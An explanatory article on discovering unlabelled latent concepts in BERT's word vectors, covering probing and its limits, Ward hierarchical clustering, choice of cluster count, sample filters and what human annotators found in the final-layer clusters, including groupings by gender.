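# Discovering latent concepts in BERT without labels, and what they show about how language models organise language

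## BERT's word vectors and the search for concepts without labels

BERT is a neural network for processing text that Google researchers published in 2018. Given a sentence, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word, and other programs can use those vectors to classify the sentence, pick out names or answer questions. BERT is trained without labels for nouns or cities, yet programs built on its vectors identify both well, and researchers have wanted to know how the vectors organise language. Most looked for categories that linguists had already defined. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, instead grouped the vectors by distance alone, asked people what the members of each group had in common, and called the groups for which people found an answer "latent concepts". Most findings on latent concepts date from 2022 and concern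 BERT and related models from 2018 to 2020, which are far smaller than those now in use.

### What BERT computes

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on English Wikipedia (2,500 million words) and a collection of books (800 million words), using two exercises that need no human labels. In the main exercise, the training program picked 15% of the positions in a text at random, and the network had to recover the original words from the context on both sides. The program put a mask symbol at 80% of the chosen positions and a random word at 10%, and left the other 10% unchanged. It didn't mask them all because the mask symbol never appears in the texts people later use the model on. In the second exercise, the network had to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source.

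BERT splits text into WordPieces, using a vocabulary of 30,000 common words and fragments of rarer ones, so an unusual name may become three or four pieces. To get one vector per word, Dalvi and colleagues averaged the vectors of each word's pieces.

Most of this research uses BERT-base, which has an embedding layer followed by 12 further layers. The embedding layer looks up a stored vector for each piece and adds two more vectors, one for the piece's position in the text and one for which of the two passages it belongs to. Each later layer recomputes every vector using information from the vectors at all the other positions, to the left and right. Each vector has 768 numbers, and the model has about 110 million adjustable parameters. A larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector and 340 million parameters.

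The word *bark* appears in both "The bark woke the neighbours" and "The bark peeled off the birch". BERT's embedding layer gives it the same 768 numbers in each sentence, since the word and its position are the same. From the first layer on, the two vectors differ, because one draws on *woke* and *neighbours* and the other on *peeled* and *birch*. A model that reads only the preceding words would still give *bark* the same vector in both, because the sentences differ only after that word. A contextual representation is the vector a model computes for one occurrence of a word, in one sentence, at one layer. Linguists call each occurrence a token and the distinct word form a word type. *Bark* is therefore one word type with two tokens here, and BERT-base computes twelve contextual representations for each token.

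Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, tested whether the surrounding words change a word's vector. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as *went* in "went to London" and in "went prone on his stomach". For each sense, they averaged the vectors of its known occurrences to get a centre. In the final layer, the vector of a word in its own sentence was closer to the centre for the wrong sense in 2.43% of cases. When they joined the two sentences with "and", the figure rose to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence had no such effect on the similarities, so the shift came from the same word appearing in its other sense. The result is also a warning that a contextual representation absorbs information from nearby words whether or not it is relevant.

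### Probing and its limits

The usual way to find out what such vectors contain is to train a probe. A researcher takes sentences in which people have marked, say, the part of speech of every word, runs them through BERT without changing the model, and trains a small classifier to predict each word's mark from its vector. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the vectors carry information about parts of speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 work on older word vectors and reviews its later spread to many models and properties. Researchers can probe for any property for which they have labelled data.

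The first limit of probing is that a probe can detect only the categories it was trained on, such as parts of speech. If BERT distinguished decimal numbers in percentages from those in sums of money, no probe would reveal it until somebody thought of the distinction and labelled data for it. This is Dalvi and colleagues' main criticism of probing, and they add that the choice of categories introduces human bias into the interpretation.

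The other limit concerns the probe itself, which is a learning machine and may learn the task with little help from the structure of the vectors. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple case: a probe can learn that *walk* is a verb by recognising the word *walk*, with no regard to its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. For each word type they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only score well by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

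selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They ran the test on ELMo, a slightly older model that also produces contextual representations. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds the numbers in the vector, reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could have got most of its score by memorising, even though the two were about equally accurate on the real tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the hidden-layer probe did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

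*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word the same tag throughout, even a word like *love* that can be a noun or a verb. It objects that the best solver would then only memorise tags, on a task that looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can learn random tags. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to the worry about probe capacity, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses randomised labels alongside a second control that randomises the probe's direction.

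### Looking for structure instead

The alternative is to look at how the vectors are arranged and apply categories afterwards. This idea is older than BERT. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues trained static vectors on news text, with one vector per word type regardless of the sentence. One of their two training methods predicts a word's neighbours. Similar words ended up close together, and words could be similar in more than one way. *France* was near *Italy*, and the difference between the vectors for *big* and *biggest* resembled the difference between those for *small* and *smallest*. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues plotted the vectors for countries and their capitals and found a regular arrangement, although the training included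 no explicit information about what a capital is.

A static vector represents both meanings of *bark* at once. BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, so one can ask whether the occurrences of a single word form groups too. Coenen and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences for a chosen word from the introductions of Wikipedia articles and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. The plot for *die* showed three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings, and one cluster was roughly ordered by the number of people dying. The plotting method is designed to preserve local clusters, so the plot alone is not convincing evidence. They therefore also ran a numerical test, assigning each new occurrence of a word to the sense with the nearest centre. This gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 71.1, against 64.8 for always guessing the most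 common sense and 70.1 for the same procedure on ELMo. The positions of BERT's vectors therefore do reflect word senses, though the improvement over guessing is not large.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much of the variation among a word's vectors the best possible single vector could explain. After correcting for the broadly similar directions of all vectors in a layer, the average was under 5% in every layer of BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2. Vectors for words such as *the* and *of*, which have hardly any separate senses, varied among the most. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of contexts a word appears in drives the variation more than ambiguity does. BERT therefore does not necessarily keep a short list of senses for each word, and groups of its vectors need not correspond to word senses. The variation could just as well reflect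 grammar, topic or position in the sentence.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, came closest to finding such groups without naming them first. Their design starts as an ordinary probe with a yes-or-no question, for instance whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date and so on) or some other noun phrase. But the classifier has to reach its answer through 32 unnamed classes. It computes a score s for each class and combines them as

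P(yes) = S / (1 + S), where S = e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s₃₂.

The classifier answers "yes" if at least one class scores high, and it assigns the phrase to the class with the highest score. The training data don't distinguish people from dates, so if the classifier puts them in different classes, it does so because the vectors made them easy to separate.

Without added penalties, the classifier tends to use only a few classes. On named entities, it spread its answers over the equivalent of 2.85 equally used classes, compared with 9.71 for the human labels. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training, one for leaving classes unused and one for spreading a single phrase across several classes. With both penalties, the figure rose to 7.00, but accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 96% to 88%.

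Some of the resulting classes matched familiar categories. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, BERT-large scored 0.70 for dates and 0.48 for persons, and tended to group people with countries and nationalities. ELMo matched persons better (0.81) than dates (0.38). Neither model separated out laws, events or languages, which all scored 0.03 or less. Other classes divided words differently from the human labels. The labels distinguish cardinal numbers (*three*) from ordinals (*third*), but both models split small numbers from large ones at around seven and grouped the small ones with the ordinals. Classes from BERT's embedding layer alone, which doesn't yet use context, had almost no relation to the human labels.

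These are strong positive results because the classifier had to form the categories more or less on its own. Michael and colleagues describe the test as "high specificity" but "low power". A match is good evidence that a category stands out in the vectors, but the vectors may still contain categories that the classifier misses. They suggest that BERT's weaker results on persons might arise simply because it splits rare names into pieces.

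The method still needs someone to choose the yes-or-no question and supply labelled examples of both answers. If the question is about named entities, the classes will divide named entities, and structure that does not help answer it has no reason to appear. Dalvi and colleagues object to this and drop the question. They cluster the raw vectors, so they do not have to worry about how powerful a probe is. Michael and colleagues had already argued that plain clustering gives the researcher little control and tends to fall back on the most obvious features, such as word form and word sense. Both points seem fair. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), who also cluster without labels, treat clustering and probing as complementary in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*.

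### What counts as a latent concept

Dalvi and colleagues define a concept loosely, as "a group of words that are meaningful" under some linguistic relation. The relation can be one of meaning (names of ice-hockey teams), grammatical form (first-person singular verbs), spelling (words that begin with *anti*) or place in the sentence. A cluster of contextual representations counts as a latent concept only once a human annotator finds the relation. If nobody can, Dalvi and colleagues class the cluster as uninterpretable, but allow that BERT may have picked up a relation that people do not grasp. Sajjad and colleagues, a team with largely the same members, use "encoded concept" for every cluster, whether or not anyone can name it, so a count of encoded concepts can include clusters that would not count as latent concepts.

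Suppose the names of ice-hockey teams do turn up in one cluster. It is easy to run three claims together at this point.

- The vectors form a group. This is a claim about distances, and it depends partly on the procedure, since a clustering algorithm with orders to produce a thousand groups will produce a thousand from any data.
- People can name the group. This depends on the annotators as well as on the vectors. Someone who has never followed hockey may see only capitalised words.
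- The model uses the group, for example when it fills a gap in a report of last night's match. Neither the distances nor the label can establish this.

Probing also had trouble supporting the last claim. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a good probe shows that a property correlates with the vectors, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. In an experiment Belinkov ran with Ravichander and Hovy, every training example had the same value for some property, which made the property useless for the model's task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's vectors.

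Showing that a model uses the information in its word vectors requires changing the vectors and observing the effect on its output. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) did this for grammar, using ablation experiments that remove part of the information in a vector. The results indicate that BERT relies on subspaces of as few as three dimensions for fine part-of-speech distinctions when it makes a verb agree with its subject. But the researchers chose those categories in advance. Dalvi and colleagues hypothesise that the groupings represent what the model has learned about language, but being able to name a cluster does not by itself show that the model uses it.

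## How word vectors are grouped into candidate concepts

Dalvi and colleagues obtained their candidate concepts by running news sentences through BERT, keeping the vectors of some of the words, and merging nearby vectors until 1,000 clusters remained. No one looked at the clusters until the merging was over, but the researchers chose which words to keep, how to measure distance and when to stop, and those choices affect which concepts the method can find.

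### From news sentences to vectors

Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences at random, about 5 million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news text. The full collection has 359 million tokens and is distributed by WMT, a yearly machine-translation conference. They used a standard program to separate words from punctuation, then ran the sentences through BERT-base-cased, the 12-layer BERT model that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters.

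Clustering all 5 million tokens would have needed far too much memory, so the researchers cut the number to about 210,000, roughly 4%. They report dropping words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than 10 times, and closed-class words (articles, prepositions, pronouns and other small sets that seldom gain members). The dropped words still influenced the remaining vectors, because BERT processed whole sentences. In "shares fell 2.4 percent", the vector for *2.4* can contain information from *percent* even if *percent* is not clustered.

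Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces is reasonable, but it probably influences which words cluster together. Averages tend to vary less than the vectors that go into them, so words with many pieces may end up near each other partly for that reason. Words that share a piece also share part of their average. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the many spelling-based clusters in BERT's lower layers to the splitting of words into pieces.

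The researchers clustered each layer separately, including the embedding layer, so every token belongs to 13 clusters, one per layer. The procedure does not link clusters in different layers, so anyone claiming that a concept persists or disappears between layers has to compare the clusters' members afterwards. With 1,000 clusters per layer, a cluster holds about 210 tokens on average.

### Merging by Ward's criterion

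The method is agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Each token starts as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters that are closest under its linkage criterion, until K clusters are left. With 210,000 tokens and K = 1,000, it performs 209,000 merges and never undoes one.

Ward's criterion determines what a merge costs. The spread of a cluster C is the sum of its members' squared distances from the cluster's mean, m_C:

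W(C) = Σ ‖x − m_C‖², summed over every vector x in C.

The squared distance here is the ordinary (Euclidean) one: subtract one vector from the other number by number, square the 768 differences and add them up. The cost of merging clusters A and B is the increase in total spread, W(A ∪ B) − W(A) − W(B), which works out to

cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²,

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of tokens in the two clusters.

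To see why, let d be the distance between the old means, m_A and m_B. The merged cluster's mean lies between them, at a distance of d × |B| / (|A| + |B|) from m_A and d × |A| / (|A| + |B|) from m_B. Measuring A's members from the new mean instead of m_A adds |A| times the square of the first distance to the spread. Measuring B's members from the new mean instead of m_B adds |B| times the square of the second. These sum to the formula above.

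Four invented points on a line are enough to show the procedure. The number in "2.4 percent" is at 0, the number in "9.6 percent" is at 1, the number in "9.6 billion dollars" is at 4, and the word *Tuesday* is at 10.

1. The two percentages are the cheapest pair. Merging them costs (1 × 1 / 2) × 1² = 0.5, whereas merging the points at 1 and 4 would cost 4.5.
2. The percentages now have their mean at 0.5. Adding the sum of money costs (2 × 1 / 3) × 3.5² = 8.17. Merging the money with *Tuesday* instead would cost 18.
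3. The three numbers have their mean at 1.67, and adding *Tuesday* costs (3 × 1 / 4) × 8.33² = 52.08.

The merges form a tree, and choosing K means choosing where to cut it.

| K | Cost of the latest merge | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | every point on its own |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 percent and 9.6 percent; 9.6 billion dollars; Tuesday |
| 2 | 8.17 | 2.4 percent, 9.6 percent and 9.6 billion dollars; Tuesday |
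| 1 | 52.08 | all four points |

A cut at K = 3 yields a cluster of percentages, and a cut at K = 2 yields a cluster of numbers. Both groupings of the four points are correct. At K = 3 the two tokens of *9.6* are in different clusters, which would be impossible with static vectors. Similarly, percentages and sums of money formed neighbouring clusters in BERT's final layer.

The size factor in the formula strongly affects which clusters merge first. The formula gives 0.5 for two single tokens at distance 1, but 50 for two clusters of 100 tokens whose means are the same distance apart. Two single tokens would have to be 10 times as far apart to reach 50. Under Ward's criterion, stray tokens are therefore absorbed early, while large clusters are slow to merge even when they are close together. If the news sample contains thousands of surnames, they are likely to end up in many clusters, however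 similar BERT's vectors for them are. The number of clusters on a subject therefore depends partly on how often the subject came up in the sample.

Other merging rules would divide the vectors differently. Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members, so a chain of intermediate points can join two groups that are far apart. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of members from the two clusters. Dalvi and colleagues considered both as ways to save memory, but kept Ward's criterion because each alternative relies on its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data.

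### Why the sample had to be small

The memory this method needs grows with the square of the number of vectors, because the program stores the distance between every pair. For 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs. At eight bytes per distance, a list of them takes 160 GB, and a full square table takes twice that. Dalvi and colleagues put the total at about 400 GB. The vectors themselves, at 768 numbers each, take well under 2 GB.

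At the same rate, clustering all 5 million tokens would take 625 times as much memory, or about 250,000 GB, while halving the sample would cut the memory needed to a quarter. The researchers therefore filtered their data heavily, and later work turned to algorithms that need less memory.

Sajjad and colleagues, who named their version of the method ConceptX, also discuss shortening the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each vector can then be described by its position along a few of those directions. They rejected this because it might lose information and they wanted to stay true to the original space. It also wouldn't have removed the main obstacle, at least for a program that stores all the distances, because 200,000 vectors form the same number of pairs however many dimensions they have.

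### Choosing the number of clusters

The researchers tried two standard methods for choosing K, the number of clusters. One, the elbow method, is to plot the total spread within clusters against K and find the bend, after which adding clusters reduces the spread only slightly. In the four-point example, the total spread is 60.75 with one cluster, 8.67 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four, so the curve bends at K = 2.

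Sajjad and colleagues found no such bend for BERT's vectors. The total kept falling as they added clusters, and adding more to lower it further led to over-clustering, with many clusters of fewer than five words. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) describe the same test in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, but write that the total "kept increasing". This is presumably a mistake, because splitting a cluster can never increase the total spread.

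The silhouette method asks how well each token fits its own cluster. Let a be the token's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The token's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is near 1 if the token is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if it is closer to another one. A token alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. In the four-point example, the average score is 0.49 at K = 2 and 0.35 at K = 3, so the method favours two clusters here as well.

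Sajjad and colleagues got the best silhouette score at K = 10. With their sample of about 250,000 tokens, that comes to some 25,000 tokens per cluster, which is too broad to isolate a concept such as hockey teams. They treated the result as a failure of the method (under-clustering), and so did Durrani and colleagues, who also got 10. But the result could instead reflect how BERT's vectors are arranged. The silhouette score is higher when clusters have clear gaps between them, so a best score at 10 suggests that the vectors form a few broad regions with fairly clear gaps, and that finer groups shade into one another. Fine groups can still be meaningful without gaps, as the colours of a spectrum are, but then the clustering procedure largely determines their boundaries and number.

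Neither method helped, so the researchers chose K, the number of clusters, by inspection. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five word types, and settled on K = 1,000. Sajjad and colleagues tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and also chose 1,000, though they say it may not be optimal. Durrani and colleagues report trying the same range on the training texts of other tasks, and chose 600.

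Very small clusters can match a grammatical category by chance. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only *good* and *great*. It counts as a perfect match for the category "adjective", but two words are weak evidence. Suppose a fifth of all words in a sample were adjectives. Two words drawn at random would both be adjectives 4% of the time, and five words would all be adjectives 0.03% of the time. Increasing K makes clusters smaller, so it raises the number of matches even if the clusters have become no more meaningful. Durrani and colleagues guard against this by counting only clusters with more than five word types.

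### How stable the results are

Sajjad and colleagues checked whether their findings depend on the number of clusters, K, by repeating the analysis with 600 clusters. For each layer, they counted the clusters that matched predefined categories, such as parts of speech or suffixes. These counts rose and fell across layers in largely the same way as in the original analysis. Durrani and colleagues also report consistent patterns with 600 and 1,000 clusters.

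This is reassuring about the patterns, but it is not a very demanding test. If the vectors are the same, both cuts come from one tree, and the 600 clusters are the 1,000 clusters after 400 more merges. Each merge involves at most two of the original clusters, so at least 200 of the 1,000 stay unchanged and the rest become parts of larger ones. The layer patterns should therefore look similar.

Sajjad and colleagues also ran a harder test by changing the data. Their main sample excluded words that occur fewer than 10 times. For the second sample, they took words that occur between 2 and 10 times in the news text and repeated the clustering. The layer patterns were again largely similar. The counts for WordNet (a dictionary database that sorts words by meaning) and LIWC (a set of word lists that psychologists use) differed slightly, which they attributed to the large number of proper nouns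 in the second sample.

Neither check can show whether the same clusters would reappear in a new sample. Only words that occur exactly 10 times qualify for both samples, so their vocabularies hardly overlap and almost nothing can be compared word by word. A direct test would draw two samples that share some tokens, cluster each separately, and count how often two shared tokens grouped together in one clustering are also together in the other. Sajjad and colleagues do not report such a count. Their evidence supports general statements, such as that grammatical groupings become more common in the higher layers, but gives much less support to the claim that any particular cluster would reappear with the same members.

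### Rare words or common words

Sajjad and colleagues' main filter is almost the opposite of the one Dalvi and colleagues describe, although the two teams largely overlap and both started with 250,000 random sentences from the same news collection.

| | Dalvi and colleagues | Sajjad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words dropped | those occurring once or more than 10 times, and closed-class words | those occurring fewer than 10 times |
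| Occurrences kept per word | 2 to 10, as a result of the filter | at most 10 |
| Size of the sample | about 210,000 tokens | about 25,000 word types with 10 contexts each |

The difference seems unlikely to be an early typing error. Dalvi and colleagues' paper has the same wording in its preprint and conference versions, and the wording of Sajjad and colleagues' paper is also the same in both of its versions. The instructions for the ConceptX code, *Analyzing Latent Concept in Pre-trained Transformer Models*, cover how to extract and cluster the vectors but give no frequency limits.

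Dalvi and colleagues may have meant that they kept at most 10 occurrences of each word and discarded the rest. One of the labels that annotators gave to their clusters is "months of the year", and names like *January* must occur far more than 10 times in 5 million tokens of news. If the filter were read strictly, as removing every word that occurs more than 10 times, that cluster could contain only abbreviations and unusual spellings. However, Sajjad and colleagues' second sample, with words that occur 2 to 10 times, fits the strict reading almost exactly, so the team evidently did build such a sample at some point. The most likely explanation is that both filters were used and the descriptions are accurate, but the published record doesn't settle it.

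The difference matters because the choice of filter affects which concepts are likely to be found. A sample of words that occur at most 10 times in 5 million tokens will contain many surnames, small towns, minor sports clubs, hyphenated compounds and unusual numbers, but few everyday nouns and verbs. BERT is also more likely to split rare words into pieces, so more of the vectors will be averages. If people then find many clusters of athletes, musicians and places, part of the reason is that the filter selected names. These clusters are still evidence about BERT, because the filter doesn't separate footballers from actors. But it is risky to infer from the number of such clusters how much of BERT's space is devoted to names.

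Sajjad and colleagues' filter favours common words over rare ones, but it gives equal weight to each word it keeps. Even if *government* occurs a thousand times and another word only 12 times, each contributes 10 vectors. This prevents common words from filling whole clusters by themselves, but also limits what the clustering can reveal about a word with several meanings. If 1 in 20 occurrences of *bank* means a riverbank, a random sample of 10 will miss that meaning about 60% of the time, and otherwise will usually contain it just once.

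In both samples, then, the proportions have little to do with those in ordinary text. If 5% of the clusters concern sport, the share of BERT's vectors for a newspaper page that fall in those clusters need not be 5%.

The choice of news also limits which concepts clustering can find. Clustering can only group words that are in the text, and news from 2018 contains plenty of sport and politics but little poetry or mathematics. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so a concept's absence from the clusters is weak evidence that BERT lacks it. Dalvi and colleagues say they would ideally cluster a large collection of text from many fields, and they name a more varied set of concepts as a goal for future work.

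### Distance in an uneven space

Ward's criterion gives equal weight to all 768 numbers in a vector, so a difference of 2 counts the same in any position. This can be a problem because BERT's vectors don't spread out evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh found that the vectors in a layer point in broadly similar directions, a property called anisotropy.

A shared direction seriously distorts cosine similarity, a common measure that compares the angles of vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 0.995. They now look almost identical, although the difference between them has not changed.

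A component shared by two vectors does not affect the Euclidean distance between them, because it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, the squared distance is 2 with and without it. Ward clustering uses only these differences, so the finding that BERT's vectors share a direction is not an objection to the method.

A position in the vector that varies much more than the others can strongly influence the clusters. Suppose that 767 of the 768 positions each have a variance of 1 across the sample and the remaining one has a variance of 767. The average squared distance between two tokens is twice the sum of the variances, so that one position accounts for half of it. Ward's criterion favours clusters with low total spread, and the easiest way to keep the spread low is to separate tokens that differ in that position. The clusters will therefore partly reflect whatever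 the position tracks, whether that is something of interest or only how close a word is to a comma.

This can go wrong in the four-point example if each point has a second coordinate for some irrelevant property, with the value 6 for "9.6 percent" and 0 for the other three. The squared distance between the two percentages rises from 1 to 37, while that between "2.4 percent" and "9.6 billion dollars" stays at 16. The first merge now joins the latter pair, adding 8 to the within-cluster sum of squares. The next merge brings in "9.6 percent", and *Tuesday* again comes last. The result at K = 2 is the same as before, but at K = 3 the cluster of percentages is gone. An irrelevant dimension of moderate size can thus remove a fine distinction and leave a coarse one intact. The most striking claims about latent concepts concern fine distinctions, so they are the most vulnerable to this problem.

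One remedy is to rescale every position to the same variance before clustering, but then positions that hardly vary, and may contain mostly noise, count as much as the others. Another is to use PCA to find and remove the few directions that vary most. PCA for compression would leave those directions dominant, because it keeps them and discards the rest. Dalvi and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that an analysis that takes principal components into account would be better controlled, and they leave it to future research. The most informative experiment would be to cluster the same tokens with and without the correction and see which of the named clusters appear both times.

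Some evidence suggests that distance from a cluster's mean is a poor guide to membership. When Dalvi and colleagues wanted to add new tokens to their finished clusters, they first assigned each token to the cluster with the nearest mean. The assignments were inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. A trained classifier, which can learn to weight the 768 numbers in each vector differently, did better. One would expect this result if unweighted distance missed some of what a cluster's tokens have in common, though it doesn't prove that a few dimensions dominate the distances.

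Sajjad and colleagues left the vectors unscaled to stay true to the original space, but unscaled values are not necessarily a better guide than scaled ones to how BERT compares words. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by learned weights. A position with a large variance may barely affect the next layer if its weights are small, while one with a small variance may affect it a great deal if its weights are large. As a result, two vectors that are far apart by Ward's criterion can have nearly the same effect on the model, and two that are close together can lead to different predictions.

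## What human annotators found in BERT's final layer

Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators to examine 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's final layer. The annotators found 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful and used 174 different labels to describe them. Some labels are much finer than those in a standard grammatical scheme, and distinguish percentages from sums of money, and rugby teams from ice-hockey clubs. Others group words by gender or religion, which raises the question of whether BERT's predictions are biased.

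### The annotators' task

The researchers drew the 279 clusters at random and limited the work to the final layer because annotation is expensive. Three annotators judged the clusters, and a consolidation step settled their disagreements. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023), which describes the annotation software, mentions six linguists instead. Both numbers could be right if three of the six judged each cluster.

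For each cluster, the annotators saw a word cloud, in which frequent words appear larger, and the sentences that the words came from. The software also let them look up unfamiliar words on Google. They answered "yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge" to two questions:

- Is the cluster meaningful?
- Do the cluster and its sibling form a meaningful group together?

Dalvi and colleagues told the annotators to call a group meaningful if its words were similar in meaning, syntax or form, and gave a group of two-digit numbers as an example. They set no minimum share of words that had to fit. Annotators who judged a group meaningful then gave it an existing label or a new one. The list of labels started empty and grew during the work, so early choices probably influenced later ones. Each label runs from general to specific, as in *semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey*, and a group can have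 several labels.

A cluster's sibling is the cluster it would merge with next if the clustering continued. For instance, a cluster of American rock bands might merge with a sibling cluster of British ones to form a group of rock bands. The software found a sibling for 187 of the 279 clusters. The other 92 would presumably have merged next with a group that already combined several clusters. The annotators judged that 142 of the 187 pairs (75.9%) formed a meaningful group when combined.

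### What the label counts show

If the annotators' judgements are right, the random sample suggests that about 84% to 90% of all clusters in the final layer are meaningful. The labels are harder to interpret.

| Type of label | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 152 | sea animals, months of the year, guns |
| Lexical | 11 | hyphenated words, words ending in *-ly* |
| Morphological | 10 | superlative adjectives, third-person singular verbs |
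| Syntactic | 1 | first word of a sentence |

One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the total as 183, but the appendix's own tables list 174.

Of the labels, 87% are semantic, but this doesn't show that BERT's final layer is organised mostly by meaning, because one label can apply to many clusters. Dalvi and colleagues also published a list of labelled groups that seems to have one entry per cluster. The only syntactic label appears in ten of its entries, while the label for characters from *Game of Thrones* appears in one. There are also far more possible semantic labels than syntactic ones, because English has only a few parts of speech but any number of topics. Most labels would therefore be semantic even if the clusters were split evenly between meaning and grammar.

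The instructions encouraged semantic labels too, because Dalvi and colleagues told the annotators to focus on semantics first, syntax second and any other aspects after that. This may have affected the label "negative action". Nine of the 22 example words the paper gives for it begin with *dis-* or *under-*, including *disobeyed*, *disqualify*, *undervalue* and *underpins*, the last of which isn't negative. An annotator told to look at spelling first might have called this a group of prefixed words. Annotators could give a cluster several labels, but the instructions probably influenced what they wrote when they gave only one.

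The subjects of the labels partly reflect the sampled text, which came from news. Of the 152 semantic labels, 16 concern sport and 29 concern geographical origin. A filter that keeps rare words will also keep many names.

### Numbers, animals and names

Two of the clusters contain decimal numbers, one with percentages, such as "9.6%" and "2.4 percent", and the other with sums of money, such as "9.6 billion Euros". They are siblings, so the next merge would combine them. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT groups decimals by form and then divides them by meaning, whereas a part-of-speech tagger would give them all the same tag.

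The annotators' labels suggest a simpler cue, the adjacent text. One group of money figures is labelled "after currency symbol" and "before suffix -illion". The two vectors for *9.6* may differ mainly because one number stood next to *percent* and the other next to *billion*. The distinction could still be useful to the model, but making it wouldn't require a deeper understanding of what money is.

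The animal clusters show how much the interpretation of a cluster depends on the name people choose for it. The examples of sea animals are *salmon*, *shellfish*, *trout*, *catfish*, *crabs*, *eel*, *herring*, *octopus*, *oyster*, *snail* and *squid*. People eat all of these, and catfish live mostly in fresh water, so "seafood" would describe the list at least as well. The examples of land animals include *ants*, *cobra*, *leopard* and *spider*, but also *Jaws*, *Paw* and *Sumatran*, which are related to animals but are not animal names.

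Dalvi and colleagues also report a separate group of flying animals. Their list of labels has no entry for flying animals, and QCRI's *BERT Concept Net*, the web page for the resulting dataset, uses birds to illustrate the label "land animal". Three groups have that label, so the vectors may well place birds in their own cluster, a distinction missing from the labels.

The clusters divide names particularly finely. A standard tagger would mark every personal name as "person", but the clusters separate baseball players, soccer players and actors. Other clusters contain surnames from one country or region, or places in Germany. These distinctions may have different sources. The surrounding words in a match report can show that a name belongs to a soccer player, while many German surnames look German in any sentence.

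Many clusters have several properties at once. One consists of hyphenated adjectives, and another of superlatives ending in *-est*. The words in a third are hyphenated, begin with *anti-* or *pro-*, and express an attitude for or against something. A fourth contains city names in capital letters at the start of a sentence, probably the datelines that open news reports.

It is hard to tell whether theme, capitalisation or position in the sentence brought the words together. For example, the group labelled "demonstration" includes *Aggression*, *Attackers*, *Backlash*, *Ceasefire*, *Clashes* and *Cops*. All are capitalised, and the group is also labelled "first word". It also includes *Counterfeiting*, which fits the capitalisation and position better than the theme. One could find out by taking the same words in lowercase from the middle of sentences and checking whether they still cluster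 together.

### Groupings by gender and origin

One cluster, labelled "feminine" and "role", contains words for women in a family, such as *Moms*, *Mothers*, *Granny* and *Aunt*, together with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. Dalvi and colleagues say the sentences don't reveal whether the people are men or women, and they attribute the grouping to associations in BERT's training data. Their example is *housekeeping*, which is in this cluster even though it comes from the sentence "Welfare staff's good housekeeping praised for uncovering disability benefits error".

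The example is weaker evidence of a stereotype than it may seem. *Maid* and *nanny* usually mean a woman, so grouping them with *aunt* reflects their meaning. *Housekeeper* is a better test, since men can do the job. But all these words concern the home, so the cluster may reflect domestic life as much as gender. *Housekeeping* in the example means careful administration, and may be in the cluster only because it resembles *housekeeper*. The clustering also must assign every token to a cluster, even a token that fits none of them well.

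Knowing which clusters contained *butler*, *uncle* and *father* would help separate gender from domestic life. If *butler* was grouped with the words for mothers and aunts, the cluster would be about households. If it was grouped with the words for uncles while *housekeeper* stayed with those for aunts, that would be much stronger evidence of gender. Dalvi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

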